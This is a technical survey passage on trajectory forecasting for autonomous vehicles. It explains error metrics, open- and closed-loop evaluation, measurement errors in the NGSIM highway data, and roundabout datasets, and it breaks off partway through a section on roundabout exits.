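# Motion forecasting for self-driving vehicles: whether highway benchmark gains carry over to roundabouts and shared space, and what forecasting errors do to planning

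## What motion forecasting does and how its errors are measured

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, is the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a vehicle that responded only to where other road users are now would often brake or steer too late. The forecasts go to a planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

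Researchers usually compare forecasting models, or forecasters, by their error in metres on recorded traffic. Much of the published progress has been measured on NGSIM, a set of vehicle tracks from American freeways. Roundabouts differ greatly from freeways, and streets that pedestrians, cyclists and cars share without lanes differ even more. Whether a lower error on freeways carries over to these places, and whether it makes driving safer, depends partly on what the error measures.

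### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car on a town street might come up behind a cyclist riding near the kerb, with a van parked a few metres ahead of her. The car's perception module turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with positions, headings and speeds, and places them on a map. The forecaster uses that list to estimate whether the cyclist will stop behind the van or swing out around it. The planner then decides whether to pass her now or hold back, and a controller converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later.

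In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) write the planner's job as an optimisation. The planner looks for the controls with the lowest penalty, which is higher for jerky or slow driving. The controls must obey the physics of the car and keep it from touching the forecast positions of other road users. A wrong forecast therefore puts an obstacle in the wrong place, so the car avoids the spot where a cyclist was forecast to be and may drive through the cyclist's actual position.

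The one-way chain from forecasting to planning is a simplification. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, points out that the car's own plan changes what others do (the cyclist may wait if she hears it coming), and that forecasting strictly before planning makes the car drive too cautiously. Some newer systems train a single network from sensor input to planned path. According to Yao, the competitive ones typically keep forecasting as an explicit intermediate task, so forecasting error still matters.

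### What goes in and what comes out

A forecaster receives the recent track of each road user (the observed history), usually a map with lanes and crossings, and sometimes the state of the traffic lights. It predicts future positions up to a fixed forecast horizon. The history and horizon lengths vary by dataset. Argoverse 2, a large set of urban recordings, provides five seconds of history and has a six-second horizon. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset provides 1.1 seconds of history and has an eight-second horizon. Both record ten positions a second, so a forecast has 60 or 80 points.

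A single predicted path is rarely enough, because a cyclist, for example, might take either of two paths. Most forecasters therefore output several possible futures, usually six, called modes, and give each a probability. Many also attach a spread to each mode, so the full output is a probability distribution over future paths given everything observed so far.

Most benchmarks score the forecast for each road user separately, which Yao calls marginal prediction. As a result, the best forecast for a cyclist and the best forecast for an oncoming car can put both in the same place at the same time. In joint prediction, each mode covers the whole scene. Newer competitions include joint prediction, but marginal prediction is still more popular because it takes less computation and is easier to score.

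The simplest forecaster of all needs no map and no training. The constant-velocity baseline assumes that each road user keeps its present speed and direction, so that after $t$ seconds

$$\hat y_t = y_0 + v_0\,t,$$

where $y_0$ is the present position and $v_0$ the present velocity. On a freeway with steady traffic this is often nearly right, which makes it a useful yardstick: a learned model that barely beats it has learned little beyond extrapolation. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, draw the same contrast between kinds of road. On highways the forecaster mostly has to extend a steady motion accurately, while at an intersection it has to cover every manoeuvre a neighbour might plausibly make.

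### Distance errors for a single forecast

Write $y_t$ for the true position at step $t$ of $T$, and $\hat y_t$ for the forecast. The average and final displacement errors are

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert ,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert .$$

Researchers average both over all test cases. Work on NGSIM more often reports the root-mean-square error at a given moment, say three seconds ahead, over $S$ cases:

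$$\mathrm{RMSE}_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert \hat y_{s,t}-y_{s,t}\rVert^2}.$$

ADE averages early and late errors, so a forecast that is good for two seconds and then becomes inaccurate can have the same ADE as one that is mediocre throughout. FDE measures only the error at the final position, so a forecast that sends the cyclist straight through the van gets a perfect FDE if it ends where she does.

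RMSE squares errors, which gives large ones more weight, so it can favour a forecast that lies between the possible outcomes even when that forecast could never come true. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the cyclist is equally likely to pass the van on the street side or on the pavement side, 2 m to either side of its midline. A forecaster that commits to one side is right half the time and 4 m off otherwise, which gives an RMSE of about 2.8 m. A forecaster that puts her in the middle, inside the van, is always 2 m off and has an RMSE of 2 m. Both forecasters have the same average distance error, 2 m.

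ADE, FDE and RMSE measure the size of an error but not its direction. In the first worked example, which is also invented, a car plans to pass a cyclist with 0.8 m between its side and her forecast position. At every step, forecast A places her 1 m too far back along the lane, and forecast B places her 1 m too close to the kerb, so all three measures are exactly 1 m for both forecasts. Under forecast A, the real gap is still 0.8 m as the car goes by. Under forecast B, she is 1 m further into the street than forecast, which is more than the planned gap, so the car hits her. If the car were following her instead of passing, an error along the lane could be the dangerous one. The harm depends on the car's planned manoeuvre, which the three formulas don't include.

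Averaging over cases can also hide rare, large errors. Suppose one forecaster errs by 0.3 m in 990 cases and by 8 m in ten, while another errs by 0.4 m every time. The first has the better average, 0.38 m, but each of its ten large errors could cause an accident. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) therefore adds a count to the usual averages: the percentage of cases whose ADE or FDE exceeds a set tolerance. The tolerance is a practical choice for that study, not an established safety limit. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) had already noted that very few of the road users in many datasets interact with anyone, so a model can predict those interactions badly with almost no effect on its benchmark score.

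### Scoring the best of several forecasts

Once a forecaster outputs $K$ modes, a benchmark has to decide which one to score. The common answer is the best one, chosen after the true path is known:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{k,t}-y_t\rVert ,\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat y_{k,T}-y_T\rVert .$$

Definitions of minADE differ slightly between papers. Yao uses the predicted trajectory with the lowest average error, whereas *LANet* (2025), a forecasting model tested on Argoverse 2, uses the one that ends closest to the true endpoint and averages the error over that trajectory.

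The miss rate turns the same idea into a yes-or-no question. It is the share of cases in which no mode ends close enough to the truth:

$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\min_k\lVert \hat y_{s,k,T}-y_{s,T}\rVert>2\text{ m}\right].$$

Argoverse 2 counts a forecast as a hit if its endpoint is within 2 m of the true one. An error of 1.9 m is therefore a hit, although 1.9 m sideways can be the difference between the cyclist's side of the street and the car's, and a miss by 2.1 m counts the same as a miss by 20 m. Waymo instead uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's true heading, whose size depends on speed, so it at least treats errors along and across the path separately.

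All best-of-$K$ measures ignore each mode's probability. In the second invented example, the forecaster predicts six modes for the cyclist over the next three seconds. She then swings out and passes the van at a steady pace.

| Forecast for the cyclist | Probability | Endpoint error |
|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the van | 60% | 6.2 m |
| Creeps up close behind the van | 15% | 5.2 m |
| Turns on to the pavement and stops | 10% | 5.8 m |
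| Swings out and passes steadily | 5% | 0.2 m |
| Swings out, then brakes | 5% | 3.0 m |
| Swings out wide and passes | 5% | 2.2 m |

Here minFDE₆ is 0.2 m and the case does not count as a miss, so the forecast looks excellent on a leaderboard. But the most probable mode is 6.2 m off. A planner that uses only that mode will assume she waits and will send the car past the van at full speed, straight at her. A planner that considers several modes might slow down, depending on how much weight it gives to a 5% chance.

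Some studies score forecasts differently. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) draws twenty forecasts per case and reports their average error, because nobody on the road can know in advance which forecast will be best. The average of the six errors above is 3.8 m. Argoverse 2 also reports brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to the endpoint error, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the best mode. If $p$ is 5%, the score rises from 0.2 to about 1.1. The correction is mild because it can never add more than the equivalent of one metre of error, even when the best mode is given almost no probability.

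Negative log-likelihood uses the probabilities fully. In the form given by Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, it is, for one road user,

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_k(y_t),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of mode $k$ and $p_k(y_t)$ the density that the mode places on the true position at step $t$. Low is good. If only the fourth mode in the table reaches the truth, its 5% contributes $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$ to the score; with a probability of 90% the contribution would have been about 0.1. The drawback is that the result is no longer in metres and has no natural zero, so it is hard to say what a difference of 0.5 means on the street. It also depends on the shape of the spread that the modellers chose. And like the other measures, it is blind to which errors lie in the car's path. Bouzidi and colleagues use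 a variant, minNLL, that again scores only the best mode.

These choices can reorder a leaderboard. Knoche and colleagues trained one network and, without changing its weights, selected its six reported endpoints in two ways. Selecting for closeness, which tends to bunch the endpoints around the most likely outcome, gave a minFDE of 1.03 m and a miss rate of 12.0% on Waymo's test set. Selecting for coverage, which spreads them out, gave 1.33 m and 9.0%. The 30 cm difference in minFDE is large for this field, since Bouzidi and colleagues found in 2025 that only 8 cm of forecast error separated the top twenty entries on Waymo's benchmark. A gain of a few centimetres may therefore be due more to how a team reports its forecasts than to a better model of traffic.

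### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All the measures so far belong to open-loop testing, which scores forecasts made from recorded data without acting on them. In closed-loop testing, a planner uses the forecasts to drive a simulated vehicle. A bad forecast can then lead to hard braking or a collision, and each forecast affects the situation from which the next one starts.

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built the best-known simulator for this, nuPlan, from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Each test starts from a recorded moment. In open-loop mode, the simulated car follows the human driver's path, whatever the planner proposes, and the benchmark measures the distance between the two paths. In closed-loop mode, the car follows the planner. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements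 or react to the car through the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's speed by the gap to the one in front. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, because the developers judged their behaviour too hard to model. They therefore never react to the car, which is a serious gap for any question about streets where pedestrians and drivers negotiate with each other.

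A closed-loop scene gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\prod_i m_i\;\times\;\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The $s_j$ are scores for keeping a safe time to collision (weight 5), making progress along the route (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and driving comfortably (2). The $m_i$ are multipliers that can reduce the score for the whole scene. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian sets the score to zero, as does leaving the drivable area or making almost no progress. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score, and hitting several sets it to zero. The car is at fault if it hits something stopped or in front of it, or has a side collision while changing lanes, but not if another vehicle hits it from behind.

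In the cyclist example, again with invented marks, a car that touches her gets 0. A car that passes her too closely, but is otherwise fast, legal and smooth, fails only the time-to-collision mark and gets 11/16, or 0.69. A car that brakes hard and waits loses its comfort mark and a fifth of its progress mark, and gets 13/16, or 0.81.

The final score is an average over scenes, which can hide rare failures, as averages do for forecasts. A planner that collides in 5% of scenes, scoring zero there, and scores 0.9 in the rest averages 0.855, ahead of one that never collides and always scores 0.85. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a later variant with more realistic reactive traffic, helps by also reporting the share of scenes with a score above zero and the share in which every core mark, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, exceeds 0.5.

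Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems in opposite order. In the 2024 results of Karnchanachari and colleagues, a learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop, against 0.30 for a simple rule-based planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance. In closed loop, the rule-based planner scored higher, by 0.73 to 0.68 with replayed traffic and 0.76 to 0.67 with reactive traffic. The reactive cars ran on nearly the same formula as the rule-based planner, which probably helped it. These scores are for planners, but the open-loop task of predicting where a human-driven car will go is close to motion forecasting. *CaRL* (2025), a planner trained by trial and error in simulation, was the first purely learned planner to beat the leading rule-based one in both traffic modes, scoring about 0.94 and 0.93. It was trained in closed loop, so its results don't show that open-loop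 scores predict driving performance.

One reason for the mismatch is that road users in a recording don't react to what the car does. In real traffic, different forecasts make the car drive differently, other road users respond, and the future to be forecast changes. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this the dynamics gap in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* Across the forecasters they tested in a simulator, ADE on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance, while error measured as the car drove using the forecasts correlated strongly with it. Bouzidi and colleagues (2025), testing newer models, also found that higher accuracy on recorded data does not always lead to better driving.

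Da and colleagues ran three learned forecasters with one planner through 9,059 recorded scenes. For each forecaster, the car drove slightly worse in scenes with lower ADE (correlations of 0.34 to 0.40). This is weak evidence that lower error harms driving, because differences between scenes alone could produce the pattern. In slow, dense traffic everyone covers little ground, so errors in metres are small, and the car also makes poor progress. The results do show that a low error in a given scene doesn't mean the car drove well there.

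### Two meanings of "transfer"

The question of whether highway gains carry over contains two separate questions. Let $E_m(A\to B)$ be the error of method $m$ after training on setting $A$ and testing on setting $B$. Model transfer means that a trained model works in a new place without retraining, so that $E_m(A\to B)$ is not much worse than $E_m(B\to B)$. Ranking transfer means that if method 1 beats method 2 when both train and test on $A$, it also beats it when both train and test on $B$. Invented numbers, in metres, show how the two come apart:

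| | Trained and tested on highway | Trained on highway, tested on roundabout | Trained and tested on roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Method 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Method 1 transfers badly and Method 2 well, but Method 1 is better in both settings when both are trained on data from the setting where they are tested. If the 1.8 in the last column were 2.5, the ranking would flip while the middle column stayed the same. The middle column alone therefore cannot settle the ranking, and the outer columns alone do not show how a car's existing model performs once the car leaves the highway.

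Published experiments usually test how well a model trained on one dataset works on another, not which method works best on the new dataset. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone, and its open-loop score fell from 0.91 there to 0.57 in Boston and 0.28 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. This is clear evidence against model transfer, but because the test included no other method, it doesn't show whether UrbanDriver is a good method for Singapore. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) tests 552 ordered pairs drawn from 24 datasets, both without retraining and after some further training on the target. It finds that a model may transfer from one dataset to another but not in the opposite direction. This result also concerns how well training on one dataset serves another.

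A model can also fail to transfer for reasons that have little to do with traffic. Yao notes that datasets differ in their sensors, map formats and sampling rates, with some recording two positions a second and others ten. These differences can make a network predict poorly on a street it would otherwise handle, and retraining removes the problem.

Rankings can also change because methods have different strengths. On a freeway, a method may win because it is better at filtering noise out of measured speeds, which matters most when everyone drives straight. At a roundabout this matters less, and a method that makes better use of the map may be more accurate. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains* (2025) studied the question for a different task, computer vision on video, and concluded that predicting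 how methods will rank on new videos is far from solved. For forecasters, the safest approach is to retrain the competing methods in the new setting and compare them there.

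## NGSIM: what a lower error on two American freeways shows

Researchers usually test highway forecasting models on recordings from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme that filmed traffic in 2005. The programme aimed to improve traffic simulators, which need realistic rules for how drivers follow, merge and change lanes. Forecasting researchers later began using the recordings, which were free and, for their time, large and detailed.

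### Ninety minutes of rush hour

According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven synchronised cameras on a 30-storey building in Emeryville, near San Francisco, filmed about 500 m of the eastbound freeway on 13 April 2005. The stretch has six lanes and an on-ramp. The agency's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) reports that eight cameras on a 36-storey building in Los Angeles filmed 640 m of the southbound freeway on 15 June 2005. That stretch has five lanes, plus an extra lane between an on-ramp and an off-ramp.

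Software extracted every vehicle's position from the video at intervals of a tenth of a second. The data cover 45 minutes at each site, in three 15-minute periods ranging from the build-up of congestion to full congestion. The usual benchmark therefore consists of 90 minutes of traffic on 1.14 km of road.

The programme also recorded two city streets, Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles and Peachtree Street in Atlanta, according to ITS JPO's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, the US transport department's page for the recordings. The Lankershim recording covers 30 minutes at three junctions with traffic lights (*Lankershim Boulevard Dataset*, the programme's fact sheet). The usual benchmark leaves out both streets, so an "NGSIM score" normally doesn't cover junction traffic.

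### How researchers split and score the tracks

Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, used a protocol that later papers have largely kept. They cut each vehicle's track into eight-second pieces and kept every other reading. The model receives the first three seconds (15 positions) and forecasts the next five (25 positions). They scored it by the RMSE at each whole second of the forecast.

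Their test set is a quarter of the tracks from each of the six 15-minute recordings, so training and test vehicles drove on the same stretches in the same minutes, often side by side. A test car may brake for the same jam as a training car just ahead of it. A good score therefore shows that a model can forecast unseen cars in traffic much like its training traffic, but not how it would do on another freeway or on the same one a week later.

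Westny, Olofsson and Frisk (2024), in *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Drone Datasets*, propose a stricter split for newer recordings. They divide each recording into ten blocks of time, assign whole blocks to training, validation or testing, and keep each vehicle in only one set. All three sets still come from the same places.

Papers also differ in how they use NGSIM. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains on 70% of the data and tests on 20%. *SemAgent* (2025) uses the usual three seconds of history and five seconds of prediction, but only the US-101 recordings. Scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even when they appear in the same table.

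### How social pooling works

The model that Deo and Trivedi introduced forecasts one vehicle at a time, from its own track and the tracks around it:

1. It takes the last three seconds of movement of the vehicle and of every neighbour up to 27 m ahead or behind, in the same lane or an adjacent one.
2. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, turns each track into 64 numbers.
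3. The model lays a grid over the road around the vehicle. It has three columns, one per lane, and 13 rows of 4.6 m, about a car's length. Each neighbour's 64 numbers go into the cell where that neighbour is.
4. Small filters slide across the grid and respond to local patterns, such as a slowing car just ahead. A pooling step keeps the strongest responses.
5. A second LSTM combines this picture of the surroundings with the vehicle's own summary and makes a forecast for each of six manoeuvres: keeping the lane, moving left or moving right, each with or without braking.

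If $X$ is the set of observed tracks, $Y$ the future path and $m_i$ a manoeuvre, the full forecast is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{i=1}^{6}P(m_i\mid X)\,P(Y\mid m_i,X).$$

The RMSE uses only the path for the most probable manoeuvre. That makes it a tougher test than minADE.

The sliding filters were new. Earlier social pooling, designed for pedestrians in crowds, gave each grid cell its own weights, so a pattern learned in one cell did not carry over to the next. Deo and Trivedi compared the two methods by removing training cases with cars in odd-numbered cells of the vehicle's own lane, and test cases with cars in even-numbered ones. The older method lost almost all its advantage over a network that ignores neighbours, while the version with sliding filters lost much less. This was a small test of distribution shift, although the training and test data came from the same freeways.

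### The scores since 2018

Deo and Trivedi's own comparison shows which information reduced the error:

| Forecaster | RMSE at 5 s on NGSIM |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 6.68 m |
| LSTM, vehicle's own track only | 6.27 m |
| Social pooling, separate weights for each cell | 4.55 m |
| Convolutional social pooling, one forecast | 4.37 m |
| Convolutional social pooling, six manoeuvres | 4.52 m |

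Learning from the vehicle's own past reduces the error by 0.41 m compared with assuming constant velocity. Adding the neighbouring vehicles reduces it by another 1.72 m, and the sliding filters reduce it by a further 0.18 m.

Later models still use neighbouring vehicles, but in different ways. PiP adds the self-driving car's planned path as an input. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a path. *X-TRACK* (2025) adds a layer that makes the forecast obey the equations of vehicle motion, and *STRAP* (2025) gives risky situations more weight in training.

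In the 2026 comparison in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, the paper's own model, CiT, has the lowest error at 3.23 m, followed by C2F-TP at 3.45 m. The lowest error is about a metre less than the 4.37 m of convolutional social pooling in 2018, and roughly half that of constant velocity.

CiT's input includes the path that one recorded car, standing in for the self-driving car, actually took over the five seconds being forecast, sampled once per second. This is partly reasonable, because a self-driving car knows its own plan. But the recorded path also reflects that driver's reactions to others. If the driver braked because the car ahead braked, the path reveals part of the answer. A simpler variant that uses the neighbours' past tracks and no future path has an error of 3.83 m. It also lacks two of CiT's other components, so the 0.60 m difference from CiT's score isn't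 due to the future path alone.

Even a constant-velocity model scores differently in different papers. *STRAP* reports an error of 6.25 m for it on NGSIM, 0.43 m less than Deo and Trivedi report. This difference must come from how each team estimated present speed, which cases it tested, or both, and it is about twice the gap between CiT and C2F-TP. The STRAP model beats its best rival, STDAN, by 3.8% at five seconds, but that margin is meaningful only because both scores come from the same comparison.

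### Mostly a gain in car following

The drop from 6.27 to 4.55 m suggests that most of the improvement comes from taking the surrounding cars into account. In stop-and-go traffic, the cars ahead largely determine when a driver will brake or pull away. Deo and Trivedi show two cases that a constant-velocity model gets wrong. In one, the vehicle is still moving steadily but the cars in front are slowing, and their model forecasts braking. In the other, the vehicle is almost stationary but the cars in front are starting to move, and their model forecasts acceleration.

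Lane changes contribute much less to the score. Westny and colleagues estimate that lane changes make up around 13% of the highway datasets they processed, which don't include NGSIM. If NGSIM has the same share and a forecaster misses every lane change by a full lane width, 3.7 m, these sideways errors add $0.13\times3.7^2\approx1.8$ to the mean squared error. The total for convolutional social pooling is $4.37^2\approx19.1$, so removing these errors would lower its RMSE only from 4.37 to 4.16 m, which a team can also achieve by forecasting speeds in a queue slightly better.

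Deo and Trivedi don't report a separate error for lane changes, but they do compare a version of their model that makes a single forecast with one that makes a forecast for each of six manoeuvres. In the lane change they illustrate, the single forecast lies between staying in the lane and moving over, while the six-manoeuvre version gives each outcome its own path. Over the whole test set, the six-manoeuvre version has the worse RMSE (4.52 against 4.37 m) but the better negative log-likelihood (4.22 against 4.51). This is consistent with RMSE's bias towards forecasts that lie between the possible outcomes.

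Westny and colleagues deal with the imbalance by selecting more lane changes, so that only about half of the forecast targets in highD, a German highway dataset, are cars keeping their lane. *STRAP* compares two versions of the same model, one trained with extra weight on risk and one without. Their average errors on NGSIM are similar, but the risk-weighted version is clearly more accurate in high-risk scenes. Errors are also generally larger where a collision is more likely.

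### Errors in the recordings

A forecast's score also depends on whether the recorded position is right, and traffic researchers doubted NGSIM's positions early on. *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (2011) proposed checks for implausible motion, such as sudden changes in acceleration, and applied them to all the NGSIM data. Montanino and Punzo (2013) found in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory* that the positions were "massively affected by measurement errors", which grow when researchers use the positions to calculate speed and acceleration. They proposed rebuilding the worst parts of each track and then filtering out the remaining noise. But Coifman and Li (2017) concluded in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that no cleaning could repair the published tracks.

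In *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*, Coifman and Li (2022) went back to the video and followed one truck on I-80 for 80 m. Its recorded position was wrong by anything from 1.2 m in one direction to 7.3 m in the other. The recorded sideways position of a car changing lanes was off by up to 1 m. Recorded speeds often stayed constant for a while and then jumped, which real speeds in slow traffic rarely do. These are worked examples, so 7.3 m is not a typical error.

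A camera alignment error affects every vehicle in the I-80 data. The NGSIM team assumed that each camera's view began exactly where the previous one ended. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found that the views overlap by 1.1 to 3.7 m, depending on the lane and the pair of cameras. Each track includes the overlap twice, so cars seem to speed up at each of the six boundaries. At 30 km/h a car covers about 42 m in five seconds, so roughly half of all five-second forecasts at that speed would cross a boundary on a 500 m stretch.

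The original tracking also left out vehicles that were already on the stretch when a recording began or still there when it ended. In the first I-80 period, Coifman and Li added 472 vehicles to the original 2,034. In a social-pooling model's grid, a missing vehicle leaves an occupied cell empty.

These errors are large compared with the improvements that papers report. The top two models in the 2026 comparison are 0.22 m apart, while crossing a single camera boundary can add more than ten times that to a vehicle's recorded path. One model in that comparison, BAT, has an error of 0.23 m after one second, yet at the far ends of the I-80 stretch one pixel of video covers up to 0.6 m of road. Some of that accuracy probably comes from reproducing patterns introduced by the tracking software.

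The gains can still be real. A constant offset doesn't affect the score, because it shifts the observed and future positions equally. Models scored on the same tracks are also subject to the same errors, so a consistent lead can reflect a real difference between them. Measurement error of this size can't explain the fall from 6.68 to 4.37 m, which fits what is known about driving in queues. The later improvements of about 0.2 m are less certain, especially between papers that split the data differently. It is also unclear how much of the remaining 3.2 to 3.5 m a better model could remove. Rescoring existing models on Coifman and Li's corrected tracks would help answer that for the first I-80 period.

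### The case for keeping NGSIM

NGSIM still has the advantage of recording congestion as it forms, with nearly every vehicle in view, whereas a car's own sensors miss whatever is hidden behind other traffic. Because researchers have used NGSIM for so long, a team can rerun convolutional social pooling on its own split and quickly see whether its set-up resembles earlier work. The programme also released its video, which let outsiders find the errors and correct some of them.

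Errors in the NGSIM tracks may have a limited effect on car following, too. Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, repaired one I-80 recording and compared traffic models fitted to the tracks before and after. The repair changed the lane-changing models but had very little effect on the car-following ones. These were conventional traffic models, not neural networks, but if the same holds for forecasters, NGSIM is most reliable for car following, which dominates its score, and least reliable for lane changes.

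### highD, a cleaner check

The highD dataset comes from drone footage of German highways. The near-vertical view avoids most of the distortion that comes with filming from a rooftop, and footage from a single camera doesn't have to be stitched together. *SocialTraj* reports that the dataset covers 110,000 vehicles at six sites and 45,000 km of driving. *STRAP* reports that a constant-velocity model has an error of 3.86 m at five seconds on highD, compared with 6.25 m on NGSIM. The difference comes partly from cleaner measurement and probably also from steadier traffic.

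*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* lists six methods on both datasets, with models trained separately for each. This makes it a test of ranking transfer between highways:

| Method | NGSIM, 5 s | highD, 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Social pooling, separate weights for each cell | 4.55 m | 3.29 m |
| Convolutional social pooling | 4.53 m | 3.31 m |
| WSiP | 4.34 m | 3.14 m |
| PiP | 4.04 m | 2.63 m |
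| C2F-TP | 3.45 m | 2.60 m |
| CiT | 3.23 m | 2.43 m |

The methods rank almost identically on the two datasets. Of the 15 pairs, 14 are in the same order on both, and the two methods in the other pair are only 2 cm apart on each. NGSIM's errors have evidently had little effect on the ranking.

The size of a model's lead on NGSIM carries over less well to highD. C2F-TP beats PiP by 59 cm on NGSIM but by 3 cm on highD, while *STRAP*'s lead over STDAN is 3.8% on NGSIM and 25.4% on highD. The order can also change, since *X-TRACK* outperforms its rivals on highD but only matches the best of them on NGSIM.

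The clearest difference between NGSIM and highD is how much a model gains from the surrounding vehicles' tracks. In the 2026 paper's ablation, which adds a model's parts one at a time, giving these tracks to a plain LSTM accounts for most of the progress on NGSIM, cutting the five-second position error from 5.44 to 3.83 m. On highD the same change cuts it only from 3.43 to 3.42 m. The negative log-likelihood on highD improves from 5.59 to 4.96, so the tracks still help the model estimate its uncertainty. This is one experiment with one design, but it fits the idea that a low error on NGSIM depends mainly on forecasting which vehicles will brake in a queue. Both datasets contain only traffic moving one way along marked lanes, so even identical results on both would leave roundabouts untested.

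Forecasters seem to transfer poorly from highways to other settings, though there is little evidence. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven released forecasters, including convolutional social pooling and BAT, without retraining them. The tests were simulated encounters with emergency vehicles, such as cars pulling aside for an ambulance or an emergency vehicle crossing a junction against a red light. None of the seven beat constant velocity on average, whereas on NGSIM convolutional social pooling had beaten it by about a third and BAT by nearly half. The test used only seven simulated episodes of 25 to 45 seconds, too few for firm conclusions about any one model.

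## Roundabouts: forecasters tested on circular roads and unseen sites

At a roundabout the road bends sharply, cars can leave at any of several exits, and entering drivers must give way to those already circulating. A forecaster trained on NGSIM or highD has had little chance to learn any of this.

### The error from assuming a straight path

A car that drives round a circle of radius $R$ at steady speed $v$ turns through an angle $\theta = vt/R$ in $t$ seconds. The constant-velocity baseline sends it straight on over the same distance, so the forecast is wrong by

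$$e(t)=R\sqrt{(\theta-\sin\theta)^2+(1-\cos\theta)^2}.$$

The first term under the root is the overshoot in the original direction of travel, and the second is the distance the car has moved sideways. For small angles the expression is close to $v^2t^2/2R$, so the error grows with the square of the speed and shrinks as the radius grows. Higher speeds on highways increase the error, but the larger radii of highway curves reduce it by far more.

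| | Turn in 3 s | Error after 1 s | After 3 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, 8 m/s, radius 15 m | 92° | 2.1 m | 17.9 m | 43.6 m |
| Highway curve, 30 m/s, radius 1,000 m | 5° | 0.5 m | 4.0 m | 11.2 m |

After three seconds, the forecast is 4 m off for the highway car, which has covered 90 m, and 18 m off for the roundabout car, which has covered only 24 m. Westny and colleagues use 16 m as a typical radius for rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts, so the example is realistic.

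The same contrast appears in real traffic, but it is smaller. *MTP-GO* (2023), which introduces a forecaster of that name, reports that a constant-velocity forecast has a final error after five seconds of 4.0 m on highD and 17.1 m on rounD. The rounD figure is well below 43.6 m because few cars circle at full speed for five seconds. Many are approaching, waiting to enter or leaving.

Curvature alone is easy to handle. A forecast that holds speed and rate of turning constant has no error for a car driving around a perfect circle at constant speed, and a map shows where the lane bends. It is harder to predict whether a car will stay on the circle and whether it will stop before entering.

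### Recordings of roundabouts

Four sets of drone recordings supply most of the evidence.

| Recordings | Places filmed | Road users tracked |
|---|---|---|
| rounD | 3 roundabouts in Germany | 13,746 |
| inD | 4 urban intersections in Germany | 11,500 |
| INTERACTION | 5 roundabouts, 4 intersections and 2 highway sites in the US, Germany and China | 40,054 |
| openDD | 7 roundabouts | 84,774 |

The largest dataset, *openDD* (Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2020), contains 62.7 hours of traffic filmed in 501 drone flights. Cars there average 6.9 m/s, a little slower than in the worked example. Only 3,402 of the tracked road users are pedestrians or cyclists, so openDD mainly records how drivers interact with each other.

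rounD is much less varied than its three sites suggest. Hasan, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021), in *Maneuver-based Anchor Trajectory Hypotheses at Roundabouts*, found that 20 of its 22 recordings fully cover the same roundabout. Zhang (2024), in *Exploring rounD Dataset for Domain Generalization in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, sorts the recordings into four layouts, but two of them (types 2 and 9) differ only in rotation and scale. They are probably one roundabout filmed from different drone positions. Together they supply more than nine tenths of the data, so a score on rounD as a whole is mostly a score for one roundabout.

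### Which exit, and who gives way

A forecaster that has learned the curve perfectly may predict that a car will keep circling when it instead leaves in a straight line. The forecast is then 18 m off after three seconds, the same error as before, because the true and forecast paths have swapped.

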